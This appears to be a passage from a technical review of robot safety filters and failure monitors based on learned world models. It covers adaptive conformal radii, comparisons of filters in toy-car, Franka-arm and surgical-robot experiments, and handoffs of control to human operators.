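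## Replacing self-assessed uncertainty with observed prediction error

On the slippery floor, surprise doubled while ensemble disagreement fell. Cao and Bansal use this kind of observed error to control a safety filter. Like UNISafe, their filter overrides an action when the safety value of its predicted outcome is too low. Instead of UNISafe's ensemble, it uses the world model's prediction errors so far in the current run to determine how far to trust the model.

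### A wider margin after bad predictions

The filter takes its world model, value function V and fallback policy from an ordinary latent safety filter. At each time step it does the following:

1. Encode the new observation as a latent state z_t and measure the prediction error e_t = ‖z_t − ẑ_t‖, where ẑ_t is the state that the model predicted.
2. Add e_t to the errors collected so far and compute a radius q from them.
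3. Predict the latent state that would follow the proposed action.
4. Search the latent states within q of that prediction for the one with the lowest value.
5. Carry out the action if this lowest value is above a threshold δ. Otherwise, switch to the fallback policy.

Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.5, and the value falls by 0.3 per unit of distance in the worst direction. The lowest value is then 0.35 within a radius of 0.5 and −0.1 within a radius of 2. If δ is 0.15, the filter allows the action with the smaller radius and blocks it with the larger one, although the prediction and the value function are the same.

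The search in step 4 follows the slope of V downhill and moves back to the edge of the allowed region whenever it goes outside. It can stop at a local minimum, so the true worst value may be lower than the one it finds. On the real robot, the filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 to 18 milliseconds for the other filters. This is within the 67 milliseconds available per step at the robot's control rate of 15 steps a second.

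A large radius also covers latent states that match no physical situation, and these can make the filter needlessly cautious. Cao and Bansal therefore cap the radius at q_max. At the start of a run, when few prediction errors have been observed, the radius equals the cap.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Split conformal prediction would set the radius once, from held-out data, and the prediction error for the heavier block would then exceed that radius on most pushes. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) instead adjusts the radius as outcomes arrive.

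Let α be the share of errors that may exceed the radius, and let M(a) be the share that actually do when the rule aims for a. On familiar data M(0.2) is about 0.2, but after a change it might be 0.6. The robot then needs a smaller setting, a*, for which M(a*) = 0.2. It cannot compute M, but each step supplies a noisy measurement of it: err_t is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 if it did not, and its average is M(α_t). This suggests the update

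α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t),

where λ is a step size. The average change is λ(α − M(α_t)), which is negative when there are too many misses, positive when there are too few, and zero at a*. The next radius is the k-th smallest of the t errors so far, where k is (t + 1)(1 − α_{t+1}) rounded up.

Cao and Bansal use α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05 in their robot experiments, so a miss lowers α_t by 0.04 and a covered step raises it by 0.01. Suppose the robot from the earlier conformal example has recorded its nine errors, from 0.2 to 1.9, and has a radius of 1.1. The floor is slippery for pushes 10 to 13 and normal again for push 14.

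| Push | Radius | Error | Miss | New α_t | New radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 | yes | 0.16 | 1.9 |
| 11 | 1.9 | 1.7 | no | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 1.7 | 1.8 | yes | 0.13 | 1.9 |
| 13 | 1.9 | 2.0 | yes | 0.09 | 2.0 |
| 14 | 2.0 | 0.6 | no | 0.10 | 2.0 |

A fixed radius of 1.1 would have missed all four slippery pushes. The adaptive radius nearly doubled but still missed three, because the errors kept growing. It stays wide after the floor returns to normal, since α_t takes ten more covered pushes to get back to 0.2.

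The radius responds more slowly to large errors after a long run of ordinary ones. With ten ordinary errors on record and α_t at 0.2, a single large error becomes the new radius. With fifty, it takes four large errors in a row for the radius to reach their size. Five misses in a row are always enough, because they bring α_t to zero, where the rule gives an infinite radius and the cap applies. The step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used for stock prices would give a steadier radius, but it would take fifty misses in a row to bring α_t to zero.

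### What the coverage theorem promises

The long-run miss rate follows from adding up the updates over T steps:

(1/T) Σ err_t − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1}) / (λT).

The right-hand side shrinks as T grows because α_t cannot drift far. Once α_t falls below zero, the radius is infinite, no error can exceed it, and the next update raises α_t again. The reverse happens above one. With α_1 = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, the miss rate is therefore within 17/T of 20%, whatever the data. Only an excess of misses is dangerous, and the limit on that excess is tighter. Since α_t can fall by at most 0.25, the number of misses in a run never exceeds 20% of T by more than five.

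This guarantee applies only to an average, so even a useless rule can satisfy it. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes one that ignores the data and uses the largest possible radius on 80% of the steps and a radius of zero on the rest. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) adds that the long-run rate does not ensure coverage at any particular moment. For example, a robot could meet its target rate even if all its misses occurred in the second before a collision.

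The adaptive rule also has the drawback that, with a constant step size, the threshold keeps moving even if every case comes from the same distribution, as Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) point out in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*. They prove that any method whose long-run miss rate must stay within a margin shrinking faster than 1/√T will have less accurate coverage at individual steps. Gibbs and Candès's margin shrinks like 1/T, so their method is affected. Steadily shrinking the step size would stabilize the threshold, but a robot that had been running for hours would then hardly react to a new floor.

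Cao and Bansal's own theorem concerns the capped radius. They set the cap from whole recorded trajectories, as UNISafe does with its threshold. In the simulated arm experiment, they took the 90th percentile of the errors in each of 100 trajectories, then the 95% quantile of those 100 numbers, which gave q_max = 2.0. An error that exceeds the capped radius must exceed either the adaptive radius or the cap. Errors exceed the adaptive radius on at most 20% + 17/T of steps. They exceed the cap on at most 10% of steps with 95% probability, provided the new run resembles the calibration runs. Adding the two shares gives the theorem that, with at least 95% probability, errors exceed the capped radius on at most 30% + 17/T of steps.

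For the real robot, the corresponding figures are 75% and 45%. In a run of 150 steps, or ten seconds, the 17/T term adds another 11 percentage points. A bound that allows misses on more than half the steps gives little assurance, so the evidence for the filter comes mainly from its experiments.

The theorem's guarantee is also weakest in unfamiliar conditions, where the filter is most needed. Adaptive conformal inference needs no assumption about the data, but capping the radius at q_max requires one. On a floor unlike any in calibration, the errors could exceed q_max at every step, and the radius could not grow to include them. Cao and Bansal note that the filter itself can break the assumption, because its recovery actions may be absent from the calibration runs. The theorem also bounds latent errors, not collisions. Even if the true next state lies within the radius, V may rate it too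 highly, because V learned its values from imagined rollouts with the old dynamics.

### A car that speeds up in one zone

Cao and Bansal trained a DreamerV3 world model on 1,500 trajectories of a toy car, then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. In the example run, the car enters the zone at step 10 and heads for an obstacle.

UNISafe's ensemble score hardly changed when the car entered the zone and stayed below its threshold until the crash. Cao and Bansal also mapped the score over the whole scene for several headings and found no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the zone. The observed prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered. The radius grew, the lowest value within it fell below δ, and the fallback policy steered the car away in time. This is a single run chosen to show the mechanism, so it can't be used to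 estimate a failure rate. The map is stronger evidence because it shows that the ensemble would have missed the change at every position and heading plotted.

### A value function checked against itself

The car also crashed with ACoFi, a filter that does use new observations. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply the same update rule to a different error. Before an action, a learned function Q(z_t, a_t) estimates how safe the action is. After it, the filter computes a second estimate from the new latent state,

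R_t = (1 − γ) ℓ(z_t) + γ min{ℓ(z_t), V(z_{t+1})},

where ℓ is the failure margin and γ a discount factor slightly below one. The error is max(Q − R, 0), so it counts only if the first estimate was too optimistic. When such errors become frequent or large, the filter demands a higher value before it lets an action through.

The new image affects this error only through the single number V(z_{t+1}), which comes from the same value function as Q. If Q was 0.30 and R is 0.32, the error is zero, even if the car is half a car length beyond its predicted position. In the slippery zone, ACoFi's error stayed at zero for several steps because the value function rated the speeding car as slightly safer than before. Cao and Bansal explain that a value function trained on a wrong world model can be self-consistent and still wrong about the real car.

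Huriot and colleagues report better results in their own tests. In a simulated driving task with 1,000 steps per run, the car spent 140 steps in states with a negative safety value when the filter used a fixed threshold, and 36 when it used ACoFi with α = 0.2. It reached about as many goals with either filter. But the filter and the count of unsafe steps both relied on the same learned value function, so if that function wrongly gave an unsafe state a positive value, both would miss the error.

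ACoFi's design has an advantage over a plain latent distance. If the model mispredicts the pattern on the wallpaper, the latent error rises but the safety value should not change, so the error would not cause ACoFi to intervene. Cao and Bansal's filter only partly avoids reacting to such errors. A larger radius does not affect the filter if V is the same everywhere within it, but the radius is equally wide in all directions, including those that matter for safety.

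### A vase and a tomato

In a more demanding simulation, a Franka arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Cao and Bansal trained the world model on 3,000 scripted attempts, 1,286 of which failed. In one example, the ordinary latent filter intervened only after the vase had tipped too far to recover. The new filter intervened earlier. The worst latent state it had found decoded to an image of the vase toppling.

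Further tests created a mismatch between the model and its observations. In some runs, each prediction covered 0.2 or 0.05 seconds instead of 0.1, and in others the images arrived up to four steps late. Under these mismatches, the new filter completed the task most often and failed much less often than either the ordinary filter or ACoFi.

UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often left the task unfinished. Its score repeatedly crossed the threshold, the fallback policy took over each time, and the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal suspect that an ensemble disagrees more often in a scene with many contacts and more possible actions. Their own filter also left more attempts unfinished under shift, partly because the original policy had never learned to resume after an interruption. They argue that an unfinished attempt is better than a broken vase, because the robot can try again. By that standard,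 UNISafe's result is better than its completion rate suggests. Which filter is preferable depends on how much worse a failure is than a delay.

A real Franka arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 recorded failures and 20 recorded successes in each of three conditions with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs. Unlike the Jenga replays, these include successes, so they can show whether a filter spoils attempts that had succeeded.

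Under ordinary conditions, all four filters rescued many throws that would otherwise have failed. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the new filter and UNISafe prevented many failures, but the ordinary filter and ACoFi prevented few. UNISafe could detect this change in advance because its ensemble takes the action as input, and the violent action was unfamiliar.

In the third condition, the images arrived ten steps late, or two thirds of a second. The best of the other filters made half as many rescues as the new one. Cao and Bansal suggest that UNISafe responds too weakly because a late image still looks familiar. The observed error stays high, however, because the commands no longer match the movement in the images. Each comparison uses only 20 replays, so small differences between filters mean little, but the difference in this condition is large and agrees with the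 toy car results.

In the robot experiments, late images and a different time step disturb the connection between the model and the robot, and the jerk is an unusual command. None of these tests changes friction or weight while leaving the commands and sensors alone. Only the toy car test makes a similar change.

### What a latent distance can miss

The filter can react only to changes that the encoder preserves. Mootz and colleagues tested this with 600 pairs of scenes from a simulated maze, in which a push was safe or dangerous depending on where a block stood. The block was visible in the images, but the world model's encoder gave both scenes in a pair almost the same latent state. A filter using that latent state treated both scenes alike in every pair, refusing the push in 484 pairs and allowing it in the other 116. An observed error computed in the same latent space would not reveal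 the block either, at least until the ball hit it and changed course. A filter using a separate encoder trained only on safety labels distinguished the two scenes in 86% of the pairs.

A small prediction error does not guarantee that a model plans well. In an extreme case, Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, removed the term that keeps LeWorldModel's encoder from collapsing. Prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, but success also fell on every task. A milder form of this problem can occur in the RSSM that Cao and Bansal use, because its training pulls the encoded state towards the prediction.

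Small changes can also be hard to distinguish from the model's ordinary errors. Suppose a latent state has 192 numbers, each with an independent prediction error of variance 1. The total squared error averages 192, with a standard deviation of about 20. A fault that shifts the outcome by a distance of 2 adds only 4 to that average, a fifth of a standard deviation. If the direction of the shift is known, the robot can measure the error along that direction alone, where the same fault shifts it by two standard deviations.

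The method for distorted commands in *How Uncertain Is My Action?* relies on this difference. In tests that pooled 20 steps, Li and colleagues found that the size of the error detected the weakest distortions with an AUROC of only 0.44 to 0.60. Their directional score did better and also estimated the distortion, so the robot could correct for it. They tested the correction on a real arm whose base joint was off by ten degrees, which the joint sensors did not register. It reduced the error in reaching a target from at least 36 millimetres to between 3 and 5.5 millimetres. The method works only for kinds of fault specified in advance, such as a rotated or rescaled command. Cao and Bansal's radius can be used without specifying the kind of fault, but it is less sensitive and does not provide a correction.

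Chance can raise the error too. In one tomato run, it spiked when the tomato bounced unpredictably in the pan. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) divides each error by the model's predicted standard deviation, so that expected noise counts for less. This helps only if the predicted noise is accurate, and Becker and Neumann found that the RSSM overestimates it. Changes in appearance can also cause false alarms. In one household scene tested in *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026), moving the camera raised the error for most of the run.

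### Warning before an action or after it

Because the error can only be observed a step late, the toy car needed room to turn after the first wrong predictions. If the zone had begun right beside the obstacle, the error would have risen only as the car crashed. The filter works best when a failure develops over several steps, as with a sliding car or a tilting dustpan, and does little to prevent one caused by a single irreversible step.

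The robot also cannot use observed prediction error to vet a plan before its first action. The initial radius, q_max, comes from old recordings and is the same for every plan. If one route crosses a strange-looking floor and another a familiar one, and the model predicts equal safety for both, the filter does not favor the familiar route. An ensemble might, since the strange floor changes its input. Later in the run, the radius reflects the floor the robot has already crossed, which may differ from the one ahead. Methods that discard imagined rollouts during training cannot use observed prediction error at all because, as *Nothing to Disagree About* points out, calculating it requires the observation that followed.

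A robot could compute both UNISafe's score and the observed error and respond when either is high, but this would cause more false alarms. Cao and Bansal compare the two but do not test a filter that combines them.

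## Stopping a robot and handing over to a person

UNISafe and Cao and Bansal's filter both respond to an alarm with an automatic fallback policy. If no fallback can be trusted, the robot has to stop and hand the controls to a person. Whether this works depends on the score that triggers the alarm, what the robot does until the person has control, and how many alarms are false.

### From alarm to takeover

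A complete handoff has six steps:

1. A monitor compares a score with a threshold, usually one set from successful runs.
2. A persistence rule filters out brief alarms, for example by requiring five of the last ten scores to exceed the threshold.
3. The robot moves into a state that it can hold safely.
4. The robot requests help and shows the person the situation.
5. The person takes control.
6. The person returns control, and the robot continues after a check that the problem is gone.

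Freezing is safe for an arm above an empty table but not for one pouring hot water. Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues (2025), in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations*, describe what a bolt-tightening robot and its operator do after a fault is detected. The operator detects the faults, so the results cover the takeover but not automatic fault detection. A supervising program first brings the arm to a safe state. The arm yields on contact, which kept the peak force at 50 newtons when the tool missed the bolt, compared with 163 for a rigid arm. The operator then turns a handheld stylus until it matches the tool's orientation, and uses it to steer the arm.

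In 20 trials, one experienced operator needed 3 to 10 seconds to take control. The operator tightened the bolt in 19 trials. In the other, the operator did not notice the danger, and the arm collided with itself.

The system needs a separate rule for returning control to the robot. In *RoboAssist* (2026), a humanoid that assists surgeons resumes an interrupted movement only after the monitor classifies the situation as safe again. If the same threshold stops and restarts a robot, a score that fluctuates around that threshold will interrupt the task repeatedly, much as UNISafe's alarms stalled the arm in the vase task. A lower threshold for restarting would reduce this problem.

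### Predicted uncertainty as an alarm

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, train a world model only on successful runs and use its predicted uncertainty to detect failures. Their robot has two arms and plugs in cables in a data centre. Nvidia's Cosmos tokenizer, a pretrained image encoder, turns pictures from the gripper cameras into latent states. From a history of latent states, joint readings and motor commands, a transformer predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every number in the next latent state. The model has only about 570,000 trainable parameters. Its training loss is

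L = 0.1 L_recon + 2 L_latent + 0.05 L_KL + L_NLL.

L_recon compares the predicted images and joint readings with the real ones, and L_latent is the squared error in latent space. L_KL pulls the predicted distribution towards a standard normal. Ward and colleagues describe L_NLL as making the real outcome likely under the prediction, which would tie σ to the size of the errors, as in VJEPA. But their published formula averages over samples from the prediction itself, which gives the prediction's entropy and would favour a small σ on every training example, however large the error. Neither version constrains σ on unfamiliar inputs.

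The alarm score is the average σ, which the robot can compute before it acts. Ward and colleagues also test the model's prediction error, which requires the next observation, and other scores that depend only on what the robot has already observed or done. They smooth each score over 50 time steps and compare the highest value in a run with a conformal threshold. The smoothing can delay an alarm because 50 steps span more than five seconds at nine scores a second, although the latest scores get the most weight.

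A technician more than 7,000 miles away steered the robot during the recordings. Most failures were dropped cables. Seven successful runs were used to set the threshold, with a target of at most 15% false alarms, and the test used seven other successful runs and nine failed ones. The table gives averages over 32 ways of dividing the successful runs between setting the threshold and testing.

| Score | Quantity measured | Failures detected | False alarms |
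|---|---|---|---|
| World model uncertainty | Average predicted σ | 95.1% | 12.1% |
| World model prediction error | Distance from prediction to outcome | 87.5% | 11.7% |
| logpZO | Density of the observed latent state | 91.3% | 13.2% |
| Autoencoder error | Error in reconstructing the observation | 45.8% | 19.4% |
| Autoencoder similarity | Distance to the nearest successful example | 55.2% | 19.3% |
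| SPARC | Smoothness of the movement so far | 25.3% | 35.3% |
| Clustering | Distance to the nearest cluster centre | 34.4% | 33.1% |
| Random numbers | Nothing | 25.7% | 44.7% |

The uncertainty score's lead over logpZO is about a third of one failed run, so the test can't show which is better. The thresholds are also unreliable. A conformal threshold should limit false alarms for any score, even random numbers, but the random scores raised false alarms in 45% of successful runs. Ward and colleagues attribute the mismatch between target and actual false-alarm rates to the small number of successful runs.

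In one failed run, uncertainty rose quickly before the robot dropped the cable. But it also rose during some failure-free attempts to grab a cable, which the operator then abandoned. Such attempts are rare in the training data, so the uncertainty score partly reflects how often each phase of the task appears there.

Ward and colleagues also tested the score in Push-T, by recolouring the block orange or green and by halving or removing its friction. Uncertainty was generally higher under all four changes. By contrast, Khan and Šiljak found that ensemble disagreement fell on a slippery floor in the same task, but they compared runs with identical actions. Ward and colleagues let the policy respond to the changed physics until it failed, so the pusher and block may have reached unusual positions. This would raise uncertainty even if the model had not detected the change in friction. Ward and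 colleagues warn that harmless changes in appearance, such as a different block colour, could cause false alarms.

### A surgical monitor that waits for the outcome

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, adapted this uncertainty score for a surgical robot and found that it detected almost nothing. Their own monitor, FoMo-FD, scores the outcome instead:

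1. Train a world model on successful demonstrations to turn random noise into the latent state four steps ahead, given the last four latent states and the commanded actions.
2. When the outcome arrives, run the model backwards from the observed latent state to find the noise that would have produced it.
3. Use the squared length of that noise vector as the score.

The latent state has 2,048 numbers, so ordinary noise has a squared length of about 2,048. An outcome that does not fit the history and the actions should map back to a longer noise vector. Unlike the distance from a single prediction, the squared length can be normal for several different outcomes, because each can map back to ordinary noise.

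For each task, the threshold is the highest score in 19 successful runs, so a new successful run from the same source has at most a 5% chance of triggering any alarm. The tests used two simulated tasks, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post, and two tasks on a real da Vinci research robot, pulling back artificial tissue and inserting a shunt. They included 80 successful runs and 320 failed ones, with 20 kinds of failure, such as dropped needles, blood on the lens and distorted commands. The table gives results for the wrist camera, except in the last row, where the policies use both cameras.

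| Score | Needs the outcome | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoMo-FD | Yes | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| FoMo-FD without actions | Yes | 83.4% | 3.8% |
| Prediction error, same world model | Yes | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| Spread of 16 predictions, same world model | No | 4.1% | 0% |
| logpZO | Latest observation only | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Disagreement among three policies | No | 32.2% | 2.5% |

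The adapted uncertainty score is the spread of sampled predictions instead of a learned σ, so it does not directly test Ward and colleagues' model. Choosing its threshold afterwards to allow 5% false alarms raised detection only to 6.9%, so a poor threshold does not explain its result. The type of failure probably matters. Huang and colleagues caused many failures by moving an object or interfering with the camera, which no score could anticipate from earlier observations, whereas a person who is about to drop a cable may first make unusual movements.

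Comparing the model's predictions with the actual outcome is not enough either, since this ordinary prediction error missed four fifths of the failures. FoMo-FD detected only 46.2% of failures with a fixed camera, which shows less of the contact between tool and tissue. With the wrist camera, it detected 98.7% of the failures that the researchers induced but 87.8% of those that the robot's policy produced on its own, which is the more relevant figure for ordinary use.

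The alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began, ranging from 0.07 seconds for blood on the lens to 3.4 seconds for an unfamiliar starting position. If a surgeon needed as long to take over as the bolting operator, the robot would have to hold still safely for several more seconds. Huang and colleagues did not test a handoff and leave recovery to future work.

### Corrections as training data

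An earlier system did connect a world model to a person. In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) have a robot imagine 200 futures of ten steps each, using its own policy to choose the actions. The monitor calls a person in either of two cases:

- The imagined states are, on average, too far from any state in the human demonstrations.
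- A classifier predicts failure with an average score above 0.6, and does so at five of the last ten steps.

The person then watches the robot and takes over if necessary. The corrections become training data for the policy, and the moments just before each takeover become examples of failure for the classifier, so it can learn to recognize failures without the robot having to crash. In the first round of deployment, however, a person has to watch all the time because the classifier has no examples yet.

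By the third round, the robot and person together succeeded in 100% and 98.7% of trials on two simulated tasks, and in 92.5% and 82.9% on two real ones. With ThriftyDAgger, in which the robot requests help based on disagreement among policies and an estimate of risk, the rates were 88.1% and 77.5% on the simulated tasks and 57.5% and 70.0% on the real ones, with a similar number of interventions. These figures include the person's work, and only one person took part in each task.

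The alarms matched human judgment only roughly. When a person watched complete runs, the steps that both the person and the monitor flagged made up 21% to 32% of the steps that either flagged. The training labels can also be wrong, because after the first round nobody is watching to intervene when the monitor misses a failure. The labelling rule would then count the steps before that failure as normal behaviour.

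*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Sirius-Fleet, which extends the method to many tasks with one shared world model. Its threshold for unfamiliar states loosens as people intervene less, from about the 78th percentile of familiar distances when a person does all the work to about the 94th when the robot does. Over three rounds, the robots' success without help rose by 13% in simulation and 45% on real tasks, and success with help stayed above 95%. But operators may also intervene less because they have become less attentive, and the threshold would loosen in that case too.

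Calibrated requests for help came from work on language models. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, in which a language model proposes several next steps and conformal prediction removes the unlikely ones. If more than one step remains, such as microwaving the metal bowl or the plastic one, the robot asks a person to choose. KnowNo needed 10 to 24% less help than the methods it was compared with. Even so, in a food-sorting task with a target success rate of 75%, the robot asked for help in 92% of trials. The guarantee of reaching the target rate assumes that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen step.

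### How many handoffs are justified

If failures are rare, most handoffs may be unjustified, as with UNISafe's uncertainty alarms. Suppose 20 of a robot's 1,000 episodes would fail. A monitor that detects 80% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of successful episodes would trigger 65 handoffs, 49 of them false alarms. The table applies the same calculation to the measured rates.

| Monitor | Detection | False alarms | Handoffs | Justified | Missed failures |
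|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 80% | 5% | 65 | 16 (25%) | 4 |
| Huang and colleagues, wrist camera | 95.6% | 2.5% | 44 | 19 (44%) | 1 |
| Ward and colleagues, uncertainty | 95.1% | 12.1% | 138 | 19 (14%) | 1 |

In Ward and colleagues' own test, where nine of 16 runs failed, about 91% of the alarms would be correct at these rates. If only 2% of runs failed, 14% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. Such a monitor may still be worth using despite the unnecessary handoffs. If the person always prevents the failure, the example monitor is worthwhile when a failure is more than about four times as bad as a handoff. That is likely in surgery but less likely for a robot that tidies toys.

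False-alarm rates per step are even easier to misread, because the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of steps. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a 100-step episode has a 63% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Lowering that to 5% would require a rate of about one in 2,000 steps.

A persistence rule can greatly reduce false alarms if they are independent. If each step has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least five of ten given steps raise one is about one in 40 million. But successive camera frames are similar, so false alarms tend to occur on consecutive steps. If each false alarm lasted ten steps, the rule would remove none of them and would only delay the real alarms. Like UNISafe, the methods of Ward and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues are calibrated on whole runs, so they don't assume independence between steps. However,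 a run longer than those used for calibration has more chances to exceed the threshold.

### Response time, workload and deployed systems

Taking control is often the shortest part of a handoff. Pagliara and colleagues cite a study of remotely controlled bolt-running at the JET fusion facility, where a bolt took a median of 163 to 240 seconds, depending on the operator's experience. Interruptions lasted from 12 seconds to more than ten minutes. A person supervising several robots could still be busy with one when another needs help. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) addresses this by assigning each failure to a local or remote operator according to skill and current workload.

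The evidence on workload is limited. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), novices who helped robots recover gave higher average ratings on all four workload scales shown. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) reports that some participants felt less tired when a robot asked for help only after a failure. One participant tried to solve a problem with written instructions instead of remote control, and misunderstandings led to collisions and lost time.

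*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) includes an example requirement that early warnings give users enough time to adjust. A score computed from an action's outcome comes too late to give such a warning about that action. None of these studies measures how quickly or accurately people respond to an alarm from a world model, and no other published work appears to either.

There also appears to be no public account of a deployed robot or vehicle that hands control to a person because its world model is uncertain. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (Ho, Ginting and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested a detector based on prediction error with a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot that read gauges in an office. One world model learned from successful readings and another from known failures, and a high error from both indicates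 an unfamiliar situation. On recorded videos, the method correctly classified about 91% of successes, known failures and unfamiliar cases. The robot responds on its own, by zooming in on a blurry gauge or returning later to one it could not read. Each classification took about three minutes, mostly because the models ran on a remote computer.

Driverless cars already use remote help on a large scale. According to Waymo's *Advice, Not Control*, about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026. The median one-way delay was about 150 milliseconds for US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, far less than the seconds a person needs to take over a robot arm. In a report on seven US operators, Senator Markey's office explains that remote staff give approvals or clarifications while the automated system remains responsible for driving.

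All seven companies told Senator Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on that. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly, so it would not cover dangerous advice.
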